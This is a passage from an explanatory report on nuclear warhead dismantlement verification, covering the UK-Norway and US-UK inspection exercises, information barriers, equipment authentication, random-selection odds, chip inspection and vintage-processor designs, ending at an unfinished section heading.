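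The inspectors also could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. A few of them saw its outer casing, and the host gave them edited documents with serial numbers and dates. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that such documents have limited value unless measurements support them. They did not solve this initialization problem.

The exercise was more informative about practical failures. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts covered some tools with sheets, which could have hidden a shielded container. They also had too few staff, so the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts realised that several answers, each harmless on its own, might together reveal a secret. One remedy was to agree to requests only in principle until the inspectors had made all of them.

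### A host that put security first

The Norwegian site was not high-security, and the planners wanted to see how stricter security rules would affect an inspection. In December 2010 they ran a shorter exercise in a low-security building on an AWE site, where staff had set up mock checkpoints. Britain now played Torland, and Norway sent the inspectors, some of whom had worked for the international chemical weapons inspectorate. The planners told the host team to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. The UK-Norway Initiative describes the outcome in *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*.

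On the first day the Norwegians asked for plans of the building, details of how the containers were made, and a look at all ten bombs. Torland refused the plans and container details because it regarded both as part of the site's physical security. It allowed two visits, each by four inspectors for at most 75 minutes. The official reason was explosives and radiation rules, but short visits by small groups were also easier to control.

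The two sides then discovered that they meant different things by "facility". The inspectors thought they had 75 minutes in the room with the container. The hosts had been counting from the entrance of the building, so the inspectors spent much of the time putting on protective clothing. Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways.

The inspectors left without knowing how material might be smuggled out. They were also supposed to plan how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier on later visits, but could not. They did not know what the container was made of, so they could not judge how its walls would alter the gamma rays. They also knew too little about the room to rule out that the host would "spoof" the detector, for example with a radioactive source hidden nearby. An information barrier makes spoofing harder to notice, because the inspector sees only a green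 light and has no spectrum to check for anything odd.

One procedure, for choosing seals, did work fairly well. The host laid out a selection of seals, and the inspectors picked one set at random to take away and destroy in testing and another to use on the container. This gave both sides some confidence in the seals, but both lost sight of the set meant for the container at points on the way there.

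The Norwegians met the formal objectives of the visit but had little confidence in the results. The Initiative concluded that a cooperative host can raise inspectors' confidence. That is plausible, but the two exercises differed in much more than the host's attitude:

| | June 2009 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mock plant in Norway | Building on an AWE site in Britain |
| Host team | Norwegian, told to collaborate | British, told to put security first |
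| Inspectors | British | Norwegian |
| Task | Follow one weapon through dismantlement | Get to know a storage building and plan later checks |
| Inspectors' confidence | High | Low |

The planners had also expected the 2010 script to leave the inspectors dissatisfied, so the cause of the lost confidence is a more useful finding than the loss itself. The host protected the building and the container, neither of which was a weapon design, and this was enough to stop the inspectors from relying on the detector.

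In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a host should ask why each piece of information is classified, because some of it could help the inspection and would do little harm if exchanged in confidence. A state that reveals part of a building's security arrangements can change them afterwards, which it cannot do with a warhead design.

### The device meets plutonium

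Meanwhile, the engineers adapted the information barrier to plutonium. It had to confirm that plutonium was present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The Russian and American machines used the inverse ratio, plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, so their maximum of 0.1 is equivalent to a minimum of 10 here.

In autumn 2012 the team took the device to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in the north of Scotland. They measured plutonium samples of hundreds of grams each, with a range of isotopic ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, watched. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised reference samples. The results let them estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

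Norway and the United Kingdom thought a light would be harder to interpret when nobody outside the host's team knows what is in the container. Laboratory tests measure how often known good and bad samples get a green light. An inspector has to judge from the light whether the object is good, and that also depends on how common bad objects are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the device passes 98% of objects above the threshold and 5% of those below it. If one object in ten is below the threshold, about one green light in 177 is false. If half of them are below it, about one in 21 is false.

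In 2010 the partners said the device also needed a mass threshold, but the version they described in 2015 measured only presence and ratio. One difficulty is that a device cannot test for a minimum mass unless the host agrees to declare one. Without that test, a fake warhead needs only enough weapons-grade plutonium to give clear peaks, far less than the 2 kilograms the AVNG required.

The team wrote the same calculations in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a high-level language that people can read fairly easily. A program called a compiler translates Ada into the binary code that the processor runs, so an inspector has to trust or check the compiler as well. The other version was in assembly language, in which each line corresponds closely to a single processor instruction. Less can change in translation, but the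 program is longer and harder to follow. The two governments did not say in 2015 which version had proved easier to check, but promised detailed technical reports later that year.

The project published its algorithm in detail on its website, and Norwegian scientists, including some from the project's own partner institutes, re-examined it. In *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) ran it on gamma data from plutonium samples, which the project had collected while developing the device. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in the way the algorithm fits peaks. They also thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and studied how other radioactive sources could spoil the result. Such interference is relevant to the spoofing that worried the inspectors in 2010, because a host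 controls what else is in the room.

Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) got more encouraging results in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*. They applied the algorithm to gamma data from used reactor fuel and compared its ratios with those from PC-FRAM, an established analysis program. The two agreed well, apart from some discrepancies that the team traced partly to other radioactive isotopes in the fuel. Used fuel is full of such isotopes, so it tests the mathematics rigorously. But the comparison can't show whether a particular box is running that mathematics on a particular day, which is what an inspector has to determine.

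### Trust is not the same as confidence

After the first three exercises, the partners found they could not say what "high confidence" meant or how much of it an inspector needed. They turned to researchers at King's College London, who separated two words that people often use interchangeably, defining *confidence* as a judgement based on evidence and *trust* as a positive expectation about the other side's motives and intentions.

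A state may trust an ally completely with almost no means of noticing if the ally changed course, or distrust a rival and still be confident of catching any violation. Norway and the United Kingdom argue that warhead verification has to produce high confidence however much the parties trust each other. They also warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in the people for confidence in the process. The 2009 inspection shows how that can happen. The teams became friendlier over the week, and the inspectors' report listed the host's cooperation alongside the physical evidence.

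The King's researchers studied the distinction in exercises that began in Norway in 2013. Students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States simulated inspections after lectures and a detailed briefing on the treaty and their rights under it. The organisers controlled the technical information and the human factors, and looked at whether these affected the students' overall assessment of the inspection. They used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation, and asked for reactions during the exercise. By November 2016 there had been eight exercises, according to Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*.

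*Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the view that secrecy will probably make complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to reach. Inspectors then have to decide what to make of what they could not see. Brunts (2020), reviewing the project's book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* by Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, describes a gap between what inspectors can see and what they must accept without seeing. He thinks this gap may matter much more in a real inspection than in a simulation, and that negotiators who ignore it could undermine the whole disarmament process.

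The students came from a wider range of countries than the officials in the earlier exercises, and the organisers could repeat the game under controlled conditions. But students lose nothing if they wrongly believe the host, and six or eight runs with mostly qualitative data cannot show how large an effect is. The exercises are better evidence that personal impressions influence inspectors' judgements than of how much weight a trained government team would give those impressions.

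### How the Americans and the British lost confidence in each other

Britain and the United States had been running exercises of their own since 2002. A 1958 agreement allows them to share classified information about nuclear weapons, so they could work in real weapons plants without causing a security breach if a method failed to protect a secret. The *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*, from the American National Nuclear Security Administration, covers the first fifteen years.

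Small decisions about how to treat visitors mattered from the start. In 2002, the hosts at Burghfield, the British assembly plant, let specially briefed staff talk to the American visitors. The visitors asked searching questions, and no secrets came out. In 2006, the hosts at Pantex, the American plant, gave staff scripted answers to the questions they expected. The British visitors began to wonder whether they were talking to real plant workers, and became more confident only as they got more answers. Scripts reduce the risk that staff will reveal a secret, but visitors can't tell whether a scripted answer is honest.

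In a 2008 exercise with two types of warhead, the two countries had no information barrier ready, so a physicist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory did the barrier's work by hand. He could do this only because the host trusted him with the data.

The largest exercise ended in November 2011. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, explain that the Americans played Tachonia and the British played Avalonia, the country whose warhead was to be dismantled. The teams spent eighteen months negotiating an agreement, choosing equipment and settling procedures. The inspection took place in a working nuclear facility at Burghfield and used a realistic mock-up with real fissile material and imitation explosives. The teams set up a "room within a room" around the workplace, a boundary of cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation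 detectors meant to reveal any attempt to remove or swap material. Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2017), in *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*, record that their laboratory developed an information barrier for the exercise, and that the two countries tested a modified version extensively in 2013 and 2014.

Unlike the 2009 exercise in Norway, this one included procedures for authenticating equipment, and these caused friction between two close nuclear allies. Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists report *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, attribute the friction to different expectations. The inspectors assumed that authentication was up to them alone and did not expect to have to explain why they ran a particular test or rejected a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could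 lead the inspectors to wrongly conclude that an honest host had not complied.

The hosts' questions and requests to take part "felt intrusive and controlling" to the inspectors. When the inspectors turned them away, the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

Both positions are reasonable. Explaining every test in advance shows a dishonest host which tests to prepare for, but an honest host who is told nothing has no protection against a mistaken or invented accusation. The teams could have settled this in the negotiations by agreeing who takes part in authentication and which decisions require an explanation. But the disagreement surprised them, despite eighteen months of negotiation and long experience of working together.

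### How far to trust a role-play

In December 2011, twelve non-nuclear states sent delegates to a London workshop on the UK–Norway exercises. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop, the delegates found the scenario realistic but expected real inspections to be more hostile. They also thought that participants with different cultures or personalities might produce different results. They noted that the Norwegians' excellent English had helped, though the two teams still misunderstood each other over ordinary words.

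Britain, Norway and the United States are military allies, and none of them had anything to gain by deceiving the others. If friendly teams that want an inspection to work still disagree about authentication, rivals have little reason to expect an easier time. High confidence among friendly teams is much weaker evidence about how inspections between rivals would go, because rivals would have stronger motives to cheat and to suspect cheating.

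A role-play also cannot show how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat. After the 2009 exercise, the participants identified several moments when the host might have diverted material or fooled a measurement. They wondered whether a real host would take such a risk, since it could not have foreseen these chances. But a state planning to cheat would have months to create its own opportunities. Testing the inspectors' defences would require a separate team told to cheat and given enough time and money to do it well.

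Later exercises involved more countries and divided the work in much the same way. In 2019 Germany and France organised one called NuDiVe, with participants from eleven countries, and they repeated it in 2022. According to the University of Hamburg, the host's staff again carried out the inspection procedures at the inspectors' request in 2022, because security rules barred the inspectors from doing so themselves.

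### A research tool, and the inspection around it

After eight years of work on the device, Norway and the United Kingdom stressed that it was a research tool for learning how two parties can build equipment that both trust. They expected several difficulties in using it in a real inspection. For example, a safety rule might keep a detector out of the room where the inspector needs it, or the equipment might take too long to set up. The partners had started with the technology and planned to fit it to a treaty later, but they came to think that designers need to know what the treaty is meant to establish, and what access it allows, before they can tell whether a measurement is useful.

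They therefore judged the inspection regime as a whole, in which individual elements may be weak. If three independent checks each miss half of all attempts to swap a warhead, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. But this calculation holds only if the checks are independent. In the exercises in Norway and at AWE, the host supplied and operated the seals, detectors and cameras inside the secure area, so one well-prepared deception might have defeated several checks at once.

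The other way to strengthen a regime is to tell the inspector more about the surrounding operation, such as how the plant works, where containers normally go and what happens in an emergency. An inspector who knows the routine can notice departures from it and ask whether anything other than the host's declaration would explain what the instruments show. Norway and the United Kingdom accept that this requires a large exchange of information, some of which the host would rather keep to itself. Torland refused to share such information in 2010, and without it the inspectors could not work out how to use the detector.

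## Why can the host and the inspector not both be sure of the same machine?

In the 2009 exercise in Norway, the players assumed that both sides had already checked and accepted the information barrier. In a real inspection, the two sides would have to do those checks and would disagree about who goes last. Suppose the inspector builds the machine, tests it and ships it to the host. The host won't put it beside a warhead until its own specialists have opened it and searched for a hidden memory or transmitter. While they are alone with the machine, they could also add a switch that turns the light green for a fake. So the inspector wants to check it again before using it, but then the host can't be sure the inspector hasn't tampered with it. More rounds of checks don't help, because only the side that looked last can feel sure. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication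 and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, expect each side to insist on the last private inspection.

Inspectors of ordinary nuclear material have an easier task because both sides can see the full measurement, so a rigged detector has to produce data that would convince an expert. An information barrier hides the measurement from the inspector, and MacArthur and Wolford's *Information Barriers and Authentication* (2001) attributes the need for authentication directly to this loss of evidence. With only a green light to go on, the inspector cannot tell a sound machine from a rigged one.

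The inspector also cannot take the machine home after the measurement and open it, because it has handled secret data and the host may fear that some trace remains. Even Britain and Norway, which designed their device jointly, would have withheld the one module that had processed the secret data.

### Who builds the machine

Traditionally, one side builds the equipment and the other has to be persuaded that it works. MacArthur and colleagues call the process inspector-driven when the inspector designs, builds and authenticates the equipment before the host certifies it. Most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency work this way. In a host-driven process, the host designs, builds and certifies the equipment, and the inspector can then try to authenticate it, often under tight restrictions. MacArthur and colleagues cite the 2000 demonstration at Los Alamos as an example of a host-driven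 process.

Inspector-built equipment is vulnerable during certification, when the host may be alone with it. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call this "a prime opportunity for tampering". The host may have the resources of a state, and a motive to use them if it hopes to keep a secret stockpile. Vavrek and colleagues assume the host could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a sign.

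If the host builds the equipment, most of its worry about leaks goes away, but the inspector has to rely on a machine made by the party that would gain by cheating. The inspector may not find a carefully hidden change during a short supervised examination. The choice of which side builds the equipment determines who has to accept more risk, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

### What New START allowed

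New START settled a milder version of the dispute. Its inspections could include neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* covered detectors from either side. If the two governments could not agree to use the host's detectors, the inspectors brought their own under these rules:

1. Before using a model for the first time, the inspecting state gave the host a sample to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse it.
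2. The inspecting state then brought between one and three sets to each point of entry, the place where inspectors arrived in the country. The host's experts had eight hours to examine them. They could partly take them apart, but without damaging them and with the other side present.
3. The sets stayed at the point of entry in the inspecting state's own tamper-proof containers. Opening the store required people from both sides.
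4. At each inspection, the inspectors looked for signs of tampering, chose a set and had up to four hours to test it. Its sensitivity to a calibration source had to be within 15% of the value measured in the laboratory.

The rules for host-supplied detectors were nearly the reverse. The inspecting state received a sample and documents explaining how it worked. Its experts could partly dismantle the stored sets while the host watched, and then put their own seals on the cases. The inspectors also chose which stored sets to test.

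The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which worked out practical details of START I, had already adopted a similar rule for handing over a sample. When Sandia replaced American detectors designed in the late 1980s, Russia examined the new model for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

As a compromise, the host could examine a sample set in private but saw the working sets only under supervision, so in principle neither side had the last private look at them. However, the supplier chose the sample. A dishonest supplier could send a clean one and alter the sets that followed, and the host could detect the change only during the supervised examination. Vavrek and colleagues point to other weaknesses. The equipment stayed in a building under the host's control between inspections, and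 inspectors checked mainly that the detectors responded to a source, with little or no search for tampering in the counter's software.

The two governments could accept these weaknesses partly because the measurement was simple and open. The host's escort placed the detector where the inspectors asked and took two readings of the natural background. An object passed as non-nuclear if its reading was no higher than the average of those two plus four times the square root of that average. An average background of 100 counts gave a limit of 140. Both sides could see every number and repeat the calculation by hand. If an information barrier were used on a real warhead, the inspector would see only the result.

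### The Los Alamos procedure of 2012

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way for both sides to gain confidence in the same machine when the measurement is secret. Their procedure has six steps:

1. **Joint design.** Host and inspector draw up the design together and cooperate as far as possible in building and testing the equipment. Each side keeps an identical copy made to the agreed design.
2. **Host certification.** The host checks several copies and satisfies itself that any of them would be safe and leak nothing.
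3. **Random selection.** The inspector picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other for examination. The two sides store any remaining copies under joint seal as spares.
4. **Teardown elsewhere.** The inspector takes the copy for examination home and studies it there.
5. **Joint testing.** The two sides test the copy chosen for the inspection in the host's facility.
6. **Use.** They measure the declared item with it.

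The host still gets the last private look at the working copy, in step 2. The inspector can accept this because the host must finish before it knows which copy the inspector will choose. In return, the inspector gets a private look at an identical copy that never comes near a warhead. If the copies really are identical, what the inspector learns about one is true of the other.

Two years earlier, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues had warned in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* against treating random selection as a cure-all. Picking a copy at random only moves the check from a few supervised hours in the host's building to the inspector's own laboratory, where a team has the time and tools to take the equipment apart completely but must still find whatever is wrong with it.

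The 2012 paper also argues that the two sides want much the same kind of machine. It lists fourteen design principles, such as simplicity, separate modules, complete documentation and parts that an outsider can fully inspect. Ten of them serve both certification and authentication. Only the host has a strong interest in ensuring that a breakdown releases no secrets and that the machine holds none when off. The inspector cares more about tamper-indicating features and protection against unauthorised access, because the machine sits in the host's building. Each side also wants to ban "black boxes", parts or procedures from the other side that it does not fully understand.

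A machine simple enough for the inspector to check is also easier for the host to check, so the design talks should be easier than the two sides' opposing fears suggest. But agreeing on the design does not settle who may be alone with the finished equipment, which was the original dispute.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed, and they leave aside the case where one does not. They expect reciprocity to restrain the host, because the host will be the inspector on the return visit. They note that either side can veto a design that does not meet its needs.

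These arguments work better for open obstruction than for secret cheating. A host that restricts its visitors unreasonably can expect the same treatment later, but tampering that nobody notices provokes no response. There may also be no return visit if the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway. A veto prevents a bad design, but not a later change to one of the copies. Joint design and joint testing therefore depend heavily on goodwill. Random selection and teardown need much less of it, but how much they protect against a host determined to cheat remains to be examined.

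### How often an altered copy would get through

Suppose there are *n* copies and the host has secretly altered *k* of them. The inspector picks one copy for use and *m* others for teardown, all at random. The tampering works if the copy in use is an altered one and every copy torn down is clean. The chance of this is

(*k* ÷ *n*) × C(*n* − *k*, *m*) ÷ C(*n* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The first factor is the chance that the inspector picks an altered copy for use. The rest is the chance that the copies torn down all come from the *n* − *k* clean ones.

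Take ten copies, two of them altered, with three teardowns. The inspector picks an altered copy for use 2 times in 10. Nine copies remain, one of them altered, and there are 84 ways to choose three of the nine. In 56 of these, all three are clean. The tampering therefore works with a chance of 0.2 × 56/84, or 13.3%. The table gives the results for other numbers of altered copies, on the assumption that a teardown always reveals an alteration:

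| Altered copies out of ten | Altered copy used, none found | Teardown finds an altered copy | Altered copies only among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |
| 8 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two altered copies give the host its best chance of success, but a cautious host might prefer to alter only one. If it alters two, a teardown exposes it four times as often as the trick succeeds, compared with three times as often if it alters one. An altered copy stored as a spare remains a danger, because the inspector may pick it for a later visit.

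If the host alters one of *n* copies, the inspector has a one in *n* chance of picking it for use. Tearing down the other copies doesn't reduce that chance, because they are all clean if the altered one is picked. With ten copies, the host has a 10% chance of success even if the inspector tears down the other nine. Only a larger batch reduces that chance, but extra teardowns still discourage cheating because they make the inspector more likely to find the altered copy when it is not in use.

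Repetition helps the inspector too. If the host alters one copy in each of ten fresh batches, and the inspector tears down three copies from each batch, the host has only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of escaping discovery every time. But if the inspection covers something important, one successful deception may be enough for the host.

The order of events also affects these odds. A host that can recognise its altered copy might present a fake warhead only when the inspector has picked that copy, and a real one otherwise. The inspector can prevent this by requiring the host to present the item before the inspector chooses a copy. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes a Sandia panel's review of another verification method. The panel singled out the inspector's last-minute choice of object and instrument as valuable, and thought it could reduce how much the inspector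 needs to authenticate the equipment.

### A published figure that covers only one case

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a similar scheme with the roles exchanged. The inspector supplies *n* copies of the instruments, and the host takes apart all but two to look for any that would leak secrets. The two sides then use the remaining pair interchangeably. Engel and Danagoulian put the chance that the inspector can introduce two malicious copies undetected at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)].

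Ten copies form 45 possible pairs, only one of which consists of the two altered copies, so the chance that this pair survives is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. The formula is correct if exactly two copies are altered and both must escape the teardown. But an inspector who wants to steal a secret may need only one altered copy. The chance that a single altered copy survives is 2/*n*, or 20% for ten copies, which is nine times the published figure. If the two sides then pick one of the two surviving copies at random for a single measurement, the chance that they use the altered copy is 10%.

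The difference greatly affects the cost. To reduce a single altered copy's chance of survival to 2.2%, the inspector would have to supply 90 copies and the host would have to take apart 88 of them. Sandia Lab News reports that the laboratory made fewer than 24 sets of its new neutron detectors for New START inspections, and those detectors were far simpler than a system with a cooled germanium crystal and dozens of neutron tubes.

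### Flaws, custody and spare copies

Random selection can't reveal a flaw that is part of the agreed design. MacArthur and colleagues say that the simplest test in the inspector's laboratory is to check whether the copy exactly matches the documents. If the design contains a mistake or a well-disguised trick, a copy that passes this test will still contain it. To find the flaw, the inspector has to understand what the design does in all circumstances, including unusual ones. Joint design helps because the inspector's engineers question each choice, but they may also overlook a mistake they helped to make.

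The calculation also assumes that a teardown always reveals an alteration. If it does so only half the time, the chance that three teardowns find a single altered copy falls from 30% to 15%. In 2010 MacArthur and colleagues thought that complete reverse engineering was possible with enough time and access. That is more plausible for a cable or a power supply than for a modern chip with millions of tiny parts, so some designers have turned to simpler circuits and new software tests.

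Even a perfect teardown shows the inspector only what the copies were like when they were selected. The working copy then has to stay in the host's building, perhaps far from the border, until the inspection. If the host can open it there, the random choice no longer protects the inspector. The inspector therefore has to rely on seals, cameras and observers, as with the warhead itself. Waiting for the teardown results before using the machine would let the inspector discover fraud in time, but it would also give somebody more time to tamper with the working copy.

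The host has a custody problem too, because it can't watch the copy that goes to the inspector's laboratory. If the inspector reports a hidden circuit, an honest host has no easy way to prove that the circuit wasn't there when the copy left the country. The hosts in the American-British exercise of 2011 had a related fear. Opening one of the jointly sealed spares with both sides present might help settle the dispute. But a clean spare would not prove that the inspector had made up the finding, because the host might have altered only the inspector's copy.

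MacArthur and colleagues hoped to reduce the cost by selecting modules instead of whole machines. Their example is a neutron counter made of six slabs, with a germanium detector underneath. Slabs are cheaper to duplicate than whole counters and easier to ship to a laboratory. But modules should not be too small, because small parts are easier to lose track of. In 2010 the team considered size a greater concern than complexity, since inspectors could study a small but complicated part at home for as long as they needed.

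Modules also raise the odds that an altered part ends up in use. Suppose the two sides make ten slabs, put six in the counter and tear down three. A single altered slab then ends up in the counter 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a single altered machine out of ten. The slab may do less damage, because it makes up only a sixth of the counter. But if one bad slab can falsify the result, the inspector needs many more spares, and much of the saving disappears.

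### Testing with a source the host cannot recognise

The inspector could instead test the machine with a radioactive source whose properties aren't stored in the machine or known to its designer, and see whether the right light comes on. MacArthur and colleagues describe this as the traditional way to test a measuring system. It is much harder with an information barrier, because suitable sources contain kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and all the measurements take place in the host's facility. The inspector can't simply carry in such a source, and the host has to know what is in its building.

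An inspector who tests the machine with caesium-137, a common laboratory source, could miss tampering. Vavrek and colleagues describe a malicious program that starts working only when the detector recognises weapons material, so it would stay inactive during the caesium test and the machine would pass. They compare this with Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during official tests and polluted more on the road. Standard uranium and plutonium sources would be a better test, but they would make the inspection harder to organise.

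Even a test with real plutonium may not be enough if the host knows when it is taking place. A rigged machine could measure every test source correctly and give a false result only for the declared warhead, after a hidden signal from the host. The inspector would ideally mix test items with declared items in similar containers, so that nobody operating the machine could tell which was inside. Some test items would have to be fakes, to check that the machine can show red as well as green. Marleau and colleagues also expect that any system would have to be shown to reject false items before an inspector could trust it.

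The host has good reasons to resist such a blind test. Its staff are responsible for the safety of every warhead and every kilogram of plutonium, so someone on its side must always know which container holds what, and that person could pass the information to the machine. MacArthur and colleagues think it is possible, though not simple, to make calibration standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts, but they found it hard to imagine how anyone could place one in the machine without the host knowing which it was. In the 2000 demonstration, for example, the operators knew which test object the Russian visitors had chosen.

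MacArthur and colleagues suggest replacing the source with a pulse generator, an electronic device that imitates the signals from neutron or gamma detectors. The inspector could switch between a pattern that should pass and one that should fail without moving any plutonium. This would test the electronics and the lights but not the detectors, which a host could also tamper with. Both sides would need to check the generator, and its signals would have to be realistic enough that a malicious program could not distinguish them from a warhead's. In 2012 the Los Alamos team knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host could allow on site. In 2024 Vavrek and colleagues still described authentication as an open problem in arms control.

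## Does simpler electronics make the machine easier to check?

Taking a copy of the machine apart helps the inspector only if the inspector can recognise an alteration. That is hard with a modern processor, which has millions or billions of transistors (electronic switches), many of them only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Its behaviour also depends on firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's chips, and on the current contents of its memory, neither of which appears in a picture of the circuit.

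Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, writes that host and inspector both want to establish that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. Tests can confirm the agreed functions, but proving that there are no others is much harder. Brotz suggests checking the equipment at every stage of its development. The two sides would compare the circuit diagram with the written requirements and the finished board with the diagram, and would check each program at every step from source code to the binary code on the chip. Before accepting a program, they would have to analyse everything it can do, and Brotz notes that many of the tools for this are still research projects or don't exist. Once they have accepted it, they can easily compare later copies with it bit by bit.

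### What imaging can find in a chip

Experts disagree about how much an inspector can learn by looking inside a chip. Kowitt and colleagues consider a chip's parts much too small for X-ray imaging. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) claims that a newer X-ray technique, ptychography, can reveal any hardware trojan (a malicious change to a chip's circuits). In ptychography, a computer combines many overlapping X-ray patterns into one sharp picture.

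X-ray imaging can now show the parts of a modern chip. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of one at a resolution of 4 nanometres. But the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, and it would take about 640,000 such samples to cover a chip 4 millimetres square. The variant that Levi and Aeppli favour can image a flat chip without cutting it, at a resolution of about 19 nanometres. Both methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, so the chip has to be taken there and back.

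Electron microscopes can also show individual transistors, but someone first has to strip away the layers above them, which destroys the chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 blind trial of this method. The researchers had chips from four generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and the original design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so a colleague made 40 small changes to the design files. An algorithm then compared the files with thousands of microscope images and found 37 of the changes. The three it missed all involved the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of logic cells.

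The algorithm also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million. That is a low error rate, but an inspector looking for one altered cell would have hundreds of flagged cells to examine. The inspector would also need the complete design files, which are often proprietary for commercial chips.

Some changes would not appear in any of these images. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) points to trojans that alter only a transistor's doping, the traces of other elements that control how it conducts. Huang also observes that the chip being checked is usually only a sample of the kind in use. If it is the same chip, strangers have handled it on its way back from the laboratory.

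Huang's own method works on a chip that is already in its device. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip, provided the packaging leaves the back exposed. The camera resolves details of about a micrometre, which is too coarse to show single logic gates in a modern chip but fine enough to reveal a large extra circuit. Huang suggests combining the pictures with self-tests designed so that any circuit able to fake the right answers would be big enough to see.

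### A processor from the 1970s

Another option is to avoid modern chips. Designers of earlier information barriers also praised simplicity, but most of their machines ran on the PC processors of the day. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, instead used the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple IIe and other early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, and its features are about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see with an optical microscope. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors, so an inspector can find out exactly what a genuine chip should look like.

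Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such a chip. It has very little computing power for a hidden program to use. A manufacturer in the 1970s is also unlikely to have planted a switch to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed.

The second reason depends on the chip being as old as it looks. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, and a state with a chip factory could produce an altered one and print an old date on it. Huang once opened a batch of memory cards with the same brand and capacity and found a variety of chips inside. An inspector would therefore have to confirm the chip's age or check its circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to study both, using X-ray microscopy for the circuit.

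Their prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe with two new circuit cards. One powers a sodium iodide gamma detector, the type used in Sandia's template device TRIS. The other turns each detector pulse into a number from 0 to 255. The computer records 262,144 pulses, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection. It corrects the energy scale with the help of a known gamma peak from thorium welding rods around the detector. Then it merges the counts into 12 broad energy bands and compares them with a template by adding up, over all 12 bands,

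(*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*

where *M* is the measured count in a band and *T* is the count in the template. The total is a standard statistical measure, χ² (chi-squared). The allowance in each band is the random error of the count, roughly its square root. In a band with 10,000 counts, a difference of 500 therefore adds 25 to the total. If the two objects match and only random error separates them, the total should be around 12.

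Kütt and Glaser tested the machine on cobalt-60 alone and on the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added, taking 150 measurements of each. The totals fell into two distinct groups, one on each side of a limit of 100. The spectra were about as sharp as those from a modern instrument. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two printed pages of characters, so a specialist could read all of it.

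The old processor is clearly fast enough, but real warheads would be a harder test because they differ from each other. TRIS tolerates a 20% difference in its americium band. In IBX II, a difference that large in a band of average size would add about 870 to the total, so the machine would reject a genuine warhead. Kütt and Glaser expect negotiators to adjust the bands, their weights and the limit.

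The prototype also contains parts that are not vintage. One of the new cards has a ready-made high-voltage module, and the other has a commercial converter chip that handles every pulse before the 6502 receives it. A rigged converter could falsify the spectrum even if the processor were genuine. The inspector would have to check the computer's memory and the detector as well. Kütt and Glaser suggest building a simpler, single-purpose computer and perhaps storing its program on punched cards, which people can inspect by eye. Kowitt and colleagues object that any vintage computer still has software and stored data that someone must authenticate.

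### A barrier with no chips

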